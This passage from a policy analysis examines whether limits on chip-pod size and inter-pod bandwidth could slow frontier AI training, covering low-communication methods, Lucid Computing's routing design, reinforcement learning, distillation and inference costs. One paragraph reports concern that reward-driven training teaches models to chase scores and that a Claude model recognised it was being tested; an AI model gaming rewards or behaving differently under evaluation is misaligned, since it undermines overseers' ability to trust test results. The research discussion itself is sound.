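The slowdown factor should also include the extra computation needed to make up for worse updates. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect of these updates by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo. They used up to eight copies of the model and 30 steps per round, and compared the models' error on unseen text.

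With eight copies, DiLoCo's error was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. The trend continued at 10 billion parameters, where the error was 0.3% higher than ordinary training's with four copies and slightly lower with two.

Small differences in error can correspond to large differences in compute. In Charles and colleagues' fit, error is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 0.095. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. Correcting an error that is 1.1% too high therefore takes about 25% more compute, and correcting one that is 0.3% too high takes about 6% more. For the smallest model with eight copies, the correction would more than double the compute.

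The penalty thus shrinks as models grow but rises with the number of copies. A 10^26-operation run in 90 days would need about 200 copies, one per GB200 rack, while the largest published runs have used about 20. The 2023 tests went up to 64 copies, but with a model of only 150 million parameters. Going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times as much compute and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. All the extra operations would count toward a legal threshold.

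Charles and colleagues also simulated how fast the links would have to be to train a 671-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training would need 324 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing (a slowdown factor of 2). For the same slowdown, DiLoCo would need 4.3 gigabits per second with 100 steps per round and 1.7 with 300, without the strong compression that Covenant-72B used.

### Training runs so far

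Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*) trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in 42 days. They used up to 14 servers of eight H100s, spread over three continents, with links of between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second. Without exchanges between servers, the chips reached 43.3% of their peak speed. With exchanges, they reached 41.4% when all the servers were in the United States and 36.0% when the servers were spread worldwide, so the exchanges alone slowed training by factors of 1.05 and 1.20.

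Covenant-72B was a much larger run, in which up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training and 1/21 of the EU's threshold. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called the run the largest of its kind.

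Lidin and colleagues report that participants spent 94.5% of the time computing, with a 70-second exchange after every 20 minutes of work. Two details make this figure less impressive than it looks:

- It measures time, not speed. Judging by the amount of text processed in each step, the chips ran at roughly a quarter of their peak speed, well below the 36% that INTELLECT-1 achieved worldwide. The slow links may not be to blame, since the software inside each server also affects speed.
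- The stated link speeds do not fit the amount of data. An update of about 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes to upload at the stated 110 megabits per second. Downloading 19 others at 500 megabits per second would take 10 minutes. The links were probably faster than stated, or some of the data moved during the computing phase.

The finished model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text. It scored higher on a broad knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on an everyday reasoning test (80.6% against 84.3%). The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the slow links hurt performance. An earlier model trained over the internet, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored only 24.2% on the knowledge test after a similar number of tokens, but it used a different method that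 exchanges data at every step.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Most copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo, largest test (2025) | 4 billion | 80 billion | 2 × 10^21 | 2 |
| DiLoCo scaling laws, largest test (2025) | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5-billion-parameter test (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 |
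| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 14 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 20 |

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the method behind the run across four American regions, lets groups of chips train without keeping pace with one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends back the result while every group continues training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports quality comparable to ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, with eight groups and about 100 times less bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the links between the four regions at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, two to five times the speed of a one-gigabit card.

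The design's central program runs on ordinary processors, so rules built into AI chips would not cover it. Groups can use different generations of chip, and more groups can join partway through. In one test, Google quadrupled the number of groups for half of the computation, which shortened the run by 38% with no loss of quality.

Google's main aim was reliability rather than bandwidth. In a simulated run on 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, ordinary training spent 58% of the time on useful work, compared with 88% for eight independent groups. Developers therefore have reasons to improve low-communication training even if no government ever limits links, and any limit would have to work despite those improvements. Researchers also continue to work on the exchanges themselves. For example, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets copies agree only approximately, so that they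 spend less time waiting for one another.

### Each pod has to hold the whole model

All the DiLoCo runs above gave each participant a complete copy of the model and its training state, which together take 1.6 terabytes for a 100-billion-parameter model.

DiLoCo increases memory use because each pod must also store the shared starting copy and its momentum. Douillard and colleagues calculate that these two additions would raise memory use by two-thirds, not counting gradients. Streaming DiLoCo keeps most of the extra data in host memory and moves only a few layers at a time onto the chips, which reduces the increase in on-chip memory to 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model. Covenant-72B's participants also moved parts of the training state to and from host memory. A limit on chip memory alone would therefore leave some room for evasion.

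The next table shows how many pods are needed to hold one copy of a model. It sizes the model for each compute total by the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, and it assumes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A pod of 16 H100s has 1.28 terabytes of chip memory, and a GB200 rack has about 13.5 terabytes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Memory for one copy | Pods of 16 H100s per copy | GB200 racks per copy |
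|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.5 TB | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 4.6 TB | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 14.6 TB | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 46 TB | 36 | 3.4 |

Memory would barely restrict a developer who used GB200 racks to reach the EU's threshold or California's. Lucid Computing assumes that developers could need only 8 bytes per parameter if they used 8-bit numbers, and a rack could then hold a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters. Memory would restrict a developer who used pods of 16 H100s much more. Even at 8 bytes per parameter, a pod could hold only about 160 billion parameters, which is enough for the treaty's ban but not for the model size that best suits the EU's threshold.

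A memory limit is stricter for mixture-of-experts models, because a pod has to store every parameter but training compute depends only on the active ones. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is suitable for an ordinary model with about 170 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so one copy needs 10.7 terabytes of memory.

A developer could also choose a smaller model that fits within the memory limit and train it on far more text. The run would still cross the legal threshold, but the result would be worse than a model of the best size for that much compute. A memory limit therefore reduces the benefit of using more compute more than it restricts how much compute a developer can use.

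If a copy of the model doesn't fit in one pod, several pods have to share it, usually through pipeline parallelism. Activations then have to cross the slow links between pods for every token, and DiLoCo doesn't reduce that traffic.

### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing built its *Traffic Shaping* design around this memory problem. The design assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion parameters and makes each pod just big enough to run one, which takes about one GB200 rack. A device at the pod's edge limits traffic to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid estimates that this limit is at least twice what the heaviest legitimate inference would need.

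The design also adds random routing. Pods can't contact one another directly, and all incoming data must pass through a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod in a group of at least 100. This makes little difference to users, because any pod can answer a question. But it makes pipeline parallelism very inefficient, because a pod that has finished its layers must pass its results to a pod that holds the next ones, and most attempts reach the wrong pod and use up its limited incoming bandwidth.

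Lucid applied this to a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for today's frontier. At 8 bytes per parameter the training state is 480 terabytes. One copy would fill the chip memory of 36 racks, or 16 if the developer also used the memory of the racks' ordinary processors. Lucid's formula for the slowdown is

slowdown factor ≥ R × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × r)

R is the number of tokens per second that an unrestricted rack could train on, which Lucid puts at 12,000. S is the number of racks that share a copy, and each token's data crosses each of the S − 1 boundaries between them twice, once forward and once back. b is the number of bytes sent per token at each crossing, f is the chance that a message reaches a rack with the right layers, and r is the link limit.

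With 16 racks per copy, f is 1/16. An uncompressed crossing takes about 33 kilobytes, which gives a slowdown factor of about 1,500. Compressing the activations fourfold would reduce the factor to about 380, and Lucid's cautious estimate is at least 350. A stronger compression method and an unusually narrow model would reduce it to about 140 if both worked, but Lucid doesn't consider either proven at this scale.

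Correcting Lucid's rack speed for sparsity halves these factors, so 350 becomes about 175. The correction doesn't change how long the developer would need under the limits, because the links determine that time. Lucid calculates that 10,000 racks, or 720,000 chips, would need about four years for a run of 10^27 operations.

The result depends heavily on who assigns pods to routers. If the data centre's operator could choose which pods sit behind each router, it could give every pod in a group the same layers, so randomly routed messages would always reach a suitable pod. Lucid estimates that the slowdown factor could then fall to about 25, and the same 10,000 racks would finish in about three months. It therefore recommends that outside auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After a reshuffle, a pod would need 30 to 70 hours to load a different part of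 the training state through its slow link.

Lucid is building a prototype of this system, so it has an interest in a favourable result. It says that an AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude produced the analysis. The main figures follow from the formula, but no one has yet tested the design against an attacker. The company describes the factors as engineering estimates, and in the analysis it claims only that the slowdown is at least 100-fold.

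The estimate does not cover smaller models. Lucid says its design does not address models that fit in one pod, or fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within a pod. This is a large exclusion, since one rack can hold a model large enough for California's threshold if the developer uses 8 bytes per parameter. According to the earlier table, a link limit of 125 MB/s would slow low-communication training of a 671-billion-parameter model by a factor of only 1.5 to 6.4. Those figures assume that a central server combines the updates, and they don't account for any loss of quality. Random routing might make it harder to exchange updates, but Lucid did not estimate by how much.

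### Why estimates differ so much

Rahman calculates that a developer using published methods could exceed the EU's threshold over ordinary internet links at about three times the cost of training in one place. Judging by the slowdown table, the cost would rise steeply with much slower links, but a factor of three is still far below Lucid's 350.

Most of the gap comes from the size of the model relative to the pod's memory. Lucid's model is so large that each copy needs at least 16 pods, so every token generates traffic on the slow links. Rahman considers much smaller models, most of which fit in one pod, so the pods need to exchange only occasional compressed updates.

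The strictness of the data limit explains little, because Lucid allows a rack about 6 megabits per second for each PFLOP/s of its 16-bit speed, about the same as the internet links in Rahman's study provide. The difference is that pods on the internet can send updates straight to one another, whereas Lucid's pods have to use the random router.

The estimates also assume different enforcement. Rahman assumes a developer who uses small, unmonitored groups of chips whose links are limited only by the speed of the internet connection. Lucid assumes that outsiders have inspected the data centre, sealed its network equipment and taken control of the routing.

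Local rules could therefore provide only part of Lucid's protection. A chip or a device at the pod's edge could enforce the pod's size and data rate, but neither can ensure that another party's router is random. Without random routing, Lucid's figure for a model ten times the size of today's largest is about 25, or about 12 after the correction for sparsity.

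## Which ways of improving a model would the limits not reach?

If pod limits and link limits worked perfectly, with no broken chips or hidden cables, pretraining one model across many pods would be slow. A tight enough link limit would make it slow even with low-communication methods. But developers can improve a model in other ways, most of which require sending little data between pods.

### Reinforcement learning

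In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. Many copies of the model generate attempts, often several per problem, and a checker scores them, for instance by running the code. A separate group of chips, the trainer, adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely and sends the new parameters to the machines that generate attempts.

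Generating attempts is ordinary inference, so copies of the model can run in separate pods or separate countries. They send text to the trainer, which sends back updated parameters.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, tested this arrangement over the internet. Their company, Prime Intellect, ran the trainer on its own cluster while volunteers around the world generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Relay servers passed the 62 gigabytes of parameters from the trainer to the volunteers in 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. During each transfer, the volunteers kept generating attempts with a slightly older version of the model, and the trainer used those attempts, so it was rarely idle.

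The volunteers' machines performed about 4.5 times as many operations as the trainer, or roughly four-fifths of the total, but sent back little data. Each round used 4,096 attempts and took the trainer about 22 minutes. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and two bytes per token, the volunteers together sent 82 megabytes per round, or about 62 kB/s.

The experiment is better evidence about logistics than about capability. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and two more weeks raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition only from 76.6% to 78.8%, a gain of less than one question out of 30. Its score on following instructions fell. Prime Intellect's next model, described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), has 106 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning used up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. This is evidence that the software scales, but it doesn't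 show that the software tolerates slow links.

Sending parameters is the step that a link limit could slow, but researchers have since greatly reduced the amount of data it requires. The trainer stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, while the machines that generate attempts use 16 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that a single update is usually so small that about 99% of the parameters round to the same 16-bit value as before. The trainer can cut traffic more than 100-fold by sending only the values that changed, and the receiving machines still end up with exactly the right model.

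The next table shows how long one delivery would take under the link limits from earlier sections.

| Link limit for the whole pod | 32 billion parameters, all sent | 32 billion, 100 times less data | 671 billion, 100 times less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 1 minute | under 1 second | 13 seconds |
| 125 MB/s (a one-gigabit card) | 8 minutes | 5 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 17 hours | 10 minutes | 3.7 hours |
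| 125 kB/s | 5.7 days | 1.4 hours | 30 hours |

The compressed times assume one delivery after every update. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates between deliveries, so its deliveries could be up to eight times larger. Even so, a limit of 125 MB/s would barely affect reinforcement learning on a model of either size. A limit of 1 MB/s would slow it, unless the trainer could learn from attempts that were many versions out of date. Jaghouar and colleagues used a delay of two rounds and suggest that four or five might work, but hadn't tested this.

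The trainer still has to fit in a pod. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 0.5 terabytes for training at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, well within the memory of 16 H100s. If one GB200 rack acted as the trainer for 90 days while other racks did 4.5 times as much work generating attempts, the total would be about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training. Several racks could also share the trainer's work. Miahi and Belilovsky adapted DiLoCo for this purpose and matched DiLoCo's results on four models, cutting traffic by a factor of more than 17 in their largest test.

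Developers already have commercial reasons to split the work this way. Jiang's *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (2026) describes keeping the trainer on fast links and generating attempts wherever chips are available. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* uses Apple computers to generate attempts for a single data-centre chip. Rules built into AI accelerators would not cover the Macs.

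### How much reinforcement learning matters

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so the share that goes to reinforcement learning is uncertain, but the effect of reinforcement learning on capability is easier to see. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

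Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, separates the two stages of training by comparing models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Some of the gain came from longer reasoning when the models answer, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of it. Still, a limit on pretraining alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 more than the stronger o3.

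Kaplan was arguing against a cap on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed. He expects such a cap would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and pod and link limits would create the same incentive. He thinks this could be less safe, because a badly designed scoring rule can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models found less misaligned behaviour in those with larger base models, with the score falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

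### Building on an existing model

A developer can also start from a finished model and train only a small part of it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original parameters stay fixed, and the developer trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, thin matrices of width 16 contain

2 × 16 × 16,384 = 524,288

numbers, 512 times fewer than the original's 268 million. If the ratio held throughout Llama 3.1 405B, its 810-gigabyte gradient would shrink to about 1.6 gigabytes. A 125 MB/s link would carry that in 13 seconds instead of almost two hours. With 10 seconds of computing per step, the slowdown factor would be 2.3 rather than about 650.

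This makes LoRA an efficient way to adapt a model across several pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list, as one of the open questions about link limits, whether developers could also use it to pretrain a model from scratch.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers, needs even less traffic. A billion tokens of answers is about 2 gigabytes, which takes half an hour to send over a 1 MB/s link. In tests by Jaghouar and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.9% on the 2024 mathematics competition and 55.1% on coding problems. DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has about 20 times as many parameters, scored 78.6% and 64.1%. QwQ-32B, which was trained from the same base model as the distilled one but with reinforcement learning, scored 76.6% in mathematics and 66.1% in coding. A 32-billion-parameter model would fit in a pod of 16 H100s,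 so the developer would need a link between pods only to fetch the answers.

### More computation for each answer

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and use more compute for each answer. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, or many copies might attempt the same problem, with a checker picking the best result. At Lucid Computing's estimated speed, a GB200 rack could generate a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each in about 10 seconds. If separate pods made the attempts, they would exchange about 2 megabytes in total.

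Based on growth rates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a unit of compute supports about 1.8 times as much work by AI agents as it did a year earlier. No existing training threshold counts the operations used for this work, because they don't train a model unless the developer later uses the agents' answers as training data.

### Better algorithms

A fixed number of operations also buys a better model every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took C operations takes

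C ÷ 6^t

after t years. A model that needed 10^26 operations last year would need about 1.7 × 10^25 today and 2.8 × 10^24 a year from now. It would fall below California's threshold at once and below the EU's after about 15 months. Epoch AI's slower estimate, a threefold improvement each year, gives 3.3 × 10^25 today.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that this has already happened to California's threshold. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource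 for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that they exceeded 10^26. He estimates that one Fable model used about 3 × 10^26 and thinks newer methods could reach the same level with a third as much compute. If he is right, the threshold still barely covers the strongest models.

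More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements, which come from large numbers of experiments. Small experiments would fit inside a pod, so link limits would slow only those that have to run at full scale. This might slow algorithmic progress somewhat.

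Local rules become outdated in the same way, and they are harder to update than a number in a statute because a limit built into a chip's circuits lasts as long as the chip works. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the result of a 10^26-operation run would fit within one GB200 rack's 90-day ceiling in under three years, or in nearly five at Epoch AI's rate. To keep that result as far out of one pod's reach as it is now, a regulator facing the sixfold rate would have to cut a 72-chip pod to 12 chips after one year and to two after the next. The link limit would also have to fall by a factor of about 2.4 a year, since a smaller training run suits a smaller model with a smaller gradient.

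### Which gaps would any compute threshold have?

Some of these gaps would exist under any threshold on training compute, even if inspectors counted every operation correctly. Others appear only when pod and link limits are used instead of a count.

| Way to improve a model | Does California's total include it? | Would pod and link limits slow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Only if the link limit is close to what inference needs |
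| Training a small part of a model | Yes, added to the original model's compute | Slightly |
| Distillation | Only the smaller model's own training | No, if the smaller model fits in a pod |
| More compute per answer | No | No |
| Better algorithms | No, since the same result takes fewer operations | No |

Reinforcement learning and partial fine-tuning are therefore the gaps specific to local rules. A developer who did 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning would cross California's threshold, but chips following those rules could do most of that work at nearly full speed. A cap on each chip's operations would slow this work, but it would also slow ordinary inference.

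Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all the gaps in the table and still defend the thresholds as a first filter, which regulators use to choose the few developers to examine. A filter doesn't have to measure how dangerous a model is. Compute suits this purpose because outsiders can observe it and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU's rule already works as a filter, because a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most capable.

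Anthropic takes roughly this position. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company always regarded 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for 10^25 instead, although it expects the change to affect it more than most developers. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), from EconoTimes, reports that Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller companies. He puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures.

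Experts even disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the compute used to train frontier models has grown quickly. As budgets rise, a fixed threshold covers more models, including ordinary ones, while better algorithms let more capable models fall below it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the capable models but requires more reviews.

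Catching a developer by mistake is tolerable in a law, where the developer fills in forms and may persuade an official to exempt it. Pod and link limits slow a harmless large pretraining run as much as a dangerous one, and the developer has no way to appeal. The measures Kaplan proposes to accompany any single measure also depend on people and tests outside the hardware. They include capability scores after reinforcement learning, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies and can test models before release.

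## What would the limits cost large-scale inference?

The case for link limits assumes that a pod serving users exchanges little data with the outside. That is true only if the pod contains everything the model needs to produce an answer, but companies now spread this work over many chips and sometimes several racks.

### How companies serve large models

Answering a request takes two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt and store intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the KV cache at each step instead of reprocessing the prompt. Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode, so operators often run the stages on separate groups of chips and send the KV cache from one group to the other.

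*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured this traffic. Eight Nvidia H200 chips reading 32,000-token prompts with MiniMax-M2.5, a model with 229 billion parameters, produced KV cache at 60 gigabits per second. That is 60 times the limit Lucid Computing would set for a whole 72-chip pod. Newer hybrid models keep only a small, fixed-size record in most of their layers, so they produce much less KV cache. Moonshot's own hybrid model, with a trillion parameters, produced about 3 gigabits per second on the same hardware.

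Exchanges between experts in mixture-of-experts models add more traffic. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, compared systems serving a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. A 72-chip GB200 rack keeps those exchanges on NVLink, whereas eight-chip servers have to send some of them over the slower network. At some settings, the rack achieved up to five times the throughput of servers with same-generation B200 chips. Software differences may explain part of that gap.

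On the newer GB300 rack, the best results came from spreading the experts over 16 chips for decode and using four to twelve prefill groups to feed each decode group. If each prefill group had eight chips, a complete serving unit would need 48 to 112 chips, so the largest would not fit in one rack.

Some services now need two kinds of rack. Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia put into full production in August 2026, is a rack of 256 chips built for fast decode that works alongside a Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work:

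- The Vera Rubin rack does prefill and sends the KV cache across once per turn.
- The Vera Rubin rack keeps the KV cache and does the calculations that use it, while the Groq rack does the rest. The racks exchange intermediate results for every token, once per full-attention layer (a layer that consults the whole context).
- The Groq rack runs a small model that guesses the next few tokens, and the large model on the Vera Rubin rack checks them. Only the guesses and corrections cross between the racks.

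Only the last arrangement would work comfortably with a tight link limit between the racks. In the second, a model that passes 7,168 numbers per token, like DeepSeek's largest, would need 143 MB/s for a single layer at 10,000 tokens per second, so an operator would have to put both racks in one pod.

### What has to cross the pod's edge

If a pod contains the prefill chips, the decode chips and all the experts, only requests and answers have to cross its edge. Lucid Computing calculated the maximum traffic for a GB200 rack serving a 6-trillion-parameter model. The rack could read at most 450,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 MB/s at four bytes of text per token, or 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Images take up more bytes per token, so requests with many images could bring in 30 to 60 MB/s.

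Outgoing text would need only 1 to 2 MB/s. A service that returns embeddings (long lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) might send 10 MB/s. Lucid's limit of 125 MB/s therefore leaves an ample margin. The margin is probably wider than Lucid estimates, because its reading speed is based on the rack's peak with sparsity, and halving that speed would halve the incoming traffic.

Figures from a real service are lower still. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reproduces statistics that DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025. The service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using an average of 227 servers with eight H800s each.

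| Traffic | Rate for 72 chips | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, text | 1.1 MB/s in, 0.3 MB/s out | The operator's token counts, at 4 bytes per token |
| Fully loaded GB200 rack, text | 5–6 MB/s in | Lucid's calculation |
| Fully loaded GB200 rack, many images | 30–60 MB/s in | Lucid's calculation |
| KV cache, Moonshot's hybrid model | 3.6 GB/s | Measured on 8 prefill chips and scaled up |
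| KV cache, MiniMax-M2.5 | 67 GB/s | Measured on 8 prefill chips and scaled up |

Lucid's limit of 125 MB/s would therefore not affect text and image services, but it would prevent pods from sending KV cache to each other. The lost performance could be modest. Moonshot's engineers modelled a system with 32 H200s doing prefill for long prompts in one data centre and 64 weaker H20s doing the remaining work in another. They calculated 54% more throughput than from 96 H20s in one place, but only about 15% more for the same money. The link between the sites would carry an average of 13 gigabits per second, 13 times Lucid's limit.

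Without compression, even DeepSeek's average incoming traffic would exceed a limit of 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests left out KV caching, and Lucid's figures are estimates, so the effect on a large commercial service has so far only been calculated.

### The cost of random routing

An AI agent calls the model many times during one task, and each call includes the whole conversation so far. Operators avoid reprocessing most of it by keeping the KV cache between calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In a typical call, the model took 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new input tokens and generated 214 output tokens. Over the whole record, the cache supplied 95.7% of the 54.9 billion input tokens. Without it, the chips would have had to process about 23 times as many input tokens.

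Lucid's design would remove most of that saving. With random routing among at least 100 pods, the next call in a conversation has at most a 1% chance of reaching the pod that holds its cache. Lucid's limit allows for the extra text that users would resend, but its inefficiency estimates are for training and don't account for rereading that text. Lucid expects random routing to affect performance under heavy load and says this needs more research.

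Its own figures for rack speed allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. A rack would take about 5,200 seconds to read the 2.34 billion new tokens in Zhu and colleagues' record and 1,900 seconds to write the 187 million output tokens, or about two hours in total. Rereading every conversation in full at each call would raise the total to 34 hours, 17 times as long. The estimate ignores the time needed to store and consult the cache, so the real ratio would be somewhat lower.

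Other services would lose less. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 million calls to Microsoft's AI services. The cache supplied 80% of the input to a research agent but only 27% for an ordinary chat service. Losing it entirely would multiply prefill work by about 5 for the agent and by 1.4 for chat. For the research agent, the model reused 89% of its context when consecutive calls went to the same group of machines and 29% when a call went to another group in the same region. Few calls moved this way, and those that did may differ from the rest in other ways.

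Pods could fetch saved context from a shared store instead of rereading it, but the link limit makes this slow. In Moonshot's hybrid model, the KV cache for a 128,000-token prompt takes up 2.4 gigabytes. Transferring it at 125 MB/s would take 19 seconds, while eight H200s could reread the prompt in 7.4 seconds.

Keeping more context inside each pod would not help much while requests are routed at random. Nvidia sells storage racks for KV caches and claims that they raise inference throughput up to fivefold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. But a developer could use the same storage to hold the training state of a model too large for the chips' memory, so Lucid wants inspectors to cap it. Sending each user back to the same pod would restore most of the cache reuse, but it would also let a developer send pipeline traffic to the pod that needs it.

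### Tools, development work and cloud customers

Lucid says the most burdensome part of its design for model developers is that a pod could only run inference. When a model needs to search the web or run code, the pod would send a short structured request to a program elsewhere, and the result would come back through the random router as a new prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' record, the average user request led to about nine model calls and eleven tool calls, so a single request would pass through the router many times.

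Lucid thinks companies that already serve models through standard software could adapt fairly easily. Development work would be disrupted more. Engineers could not debug interactively inside a pod, install packages as needed, read directly from a data store or fine-tune a model. Lucid thinks many of these tasks could move to machines outside the pod, but if those machines had AI accelerators, a regulator would need rules for them as well.

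Cloud customers would face similar restrictions. Google offers its newest chips with "bare metal access", which lets customers run any software directly on the hardware. Customers could not have this access in a pod restricted to inference. ServeTheHome reports that Google can also divide its pods into slices of any size or shape and replace failed chips automatically. Pods with fixed membership would lose this flexibility, and a customer whose job needed slightly more than one pod would have to run it over slow links.

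### Loading a model

Before a pod can serve a model, its chips have to load the model's weights (parameters). At one byte each, 6 trillion parameters take up 6 terabytes, which would take about 13 hours to load at 125 MB/s and about 69 days at 1 MB/s.

At the faster rate, an operator could plan around the delay when introducing a new model, but it could not move pods quickly from one model to another as demand changed. A power cut could also put Lucid's example pod out of service for 13 hours, because its 4 terabytes of fast storage are too little for a copy of the weights at that precision. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would halve their size and solve that problem, though it might reduce quality.

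At 1 MB/s, the operator would need an exception for loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest three, which ask different things of an outside party.

The rules could limit total data over a long period instead of the rate at each moment. A chip or edge device could enforce this alone, but a developer could use the allowance for training. An extra 6 terabytes a month on top of a 1 MB/s limit would raise the average to 3.3 MB/s. Low-communication training of a 671-billion-parameter model with Covenant-72B's settings would then slow down by a factor of about 20 instead of about 60.

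A regulator could also permit infrequent bursts. Low-communication training sends its updates in infrequent bursts too, so someone outside the pod would have to decide which bursts were legitimate.

The strictest option is the trusted server, where inspectors would check each model first. The inspectors would also see cloud customers' models, and the models' owners would have to trust them with files that competitors would like to steal.

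A fourth option is to limit only outgoing data, as the US government's 2023 request allowed. Operators could then load models without anyone's approval, and a tight limit would still slow low-communication training. But misdirected data would no longer clog the pods' incoming links, so Lucid's random router would lose its main effect, and the slowdown would fall from a factor of 350 to about 25.

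### Why a pod for serving is also a pod for training

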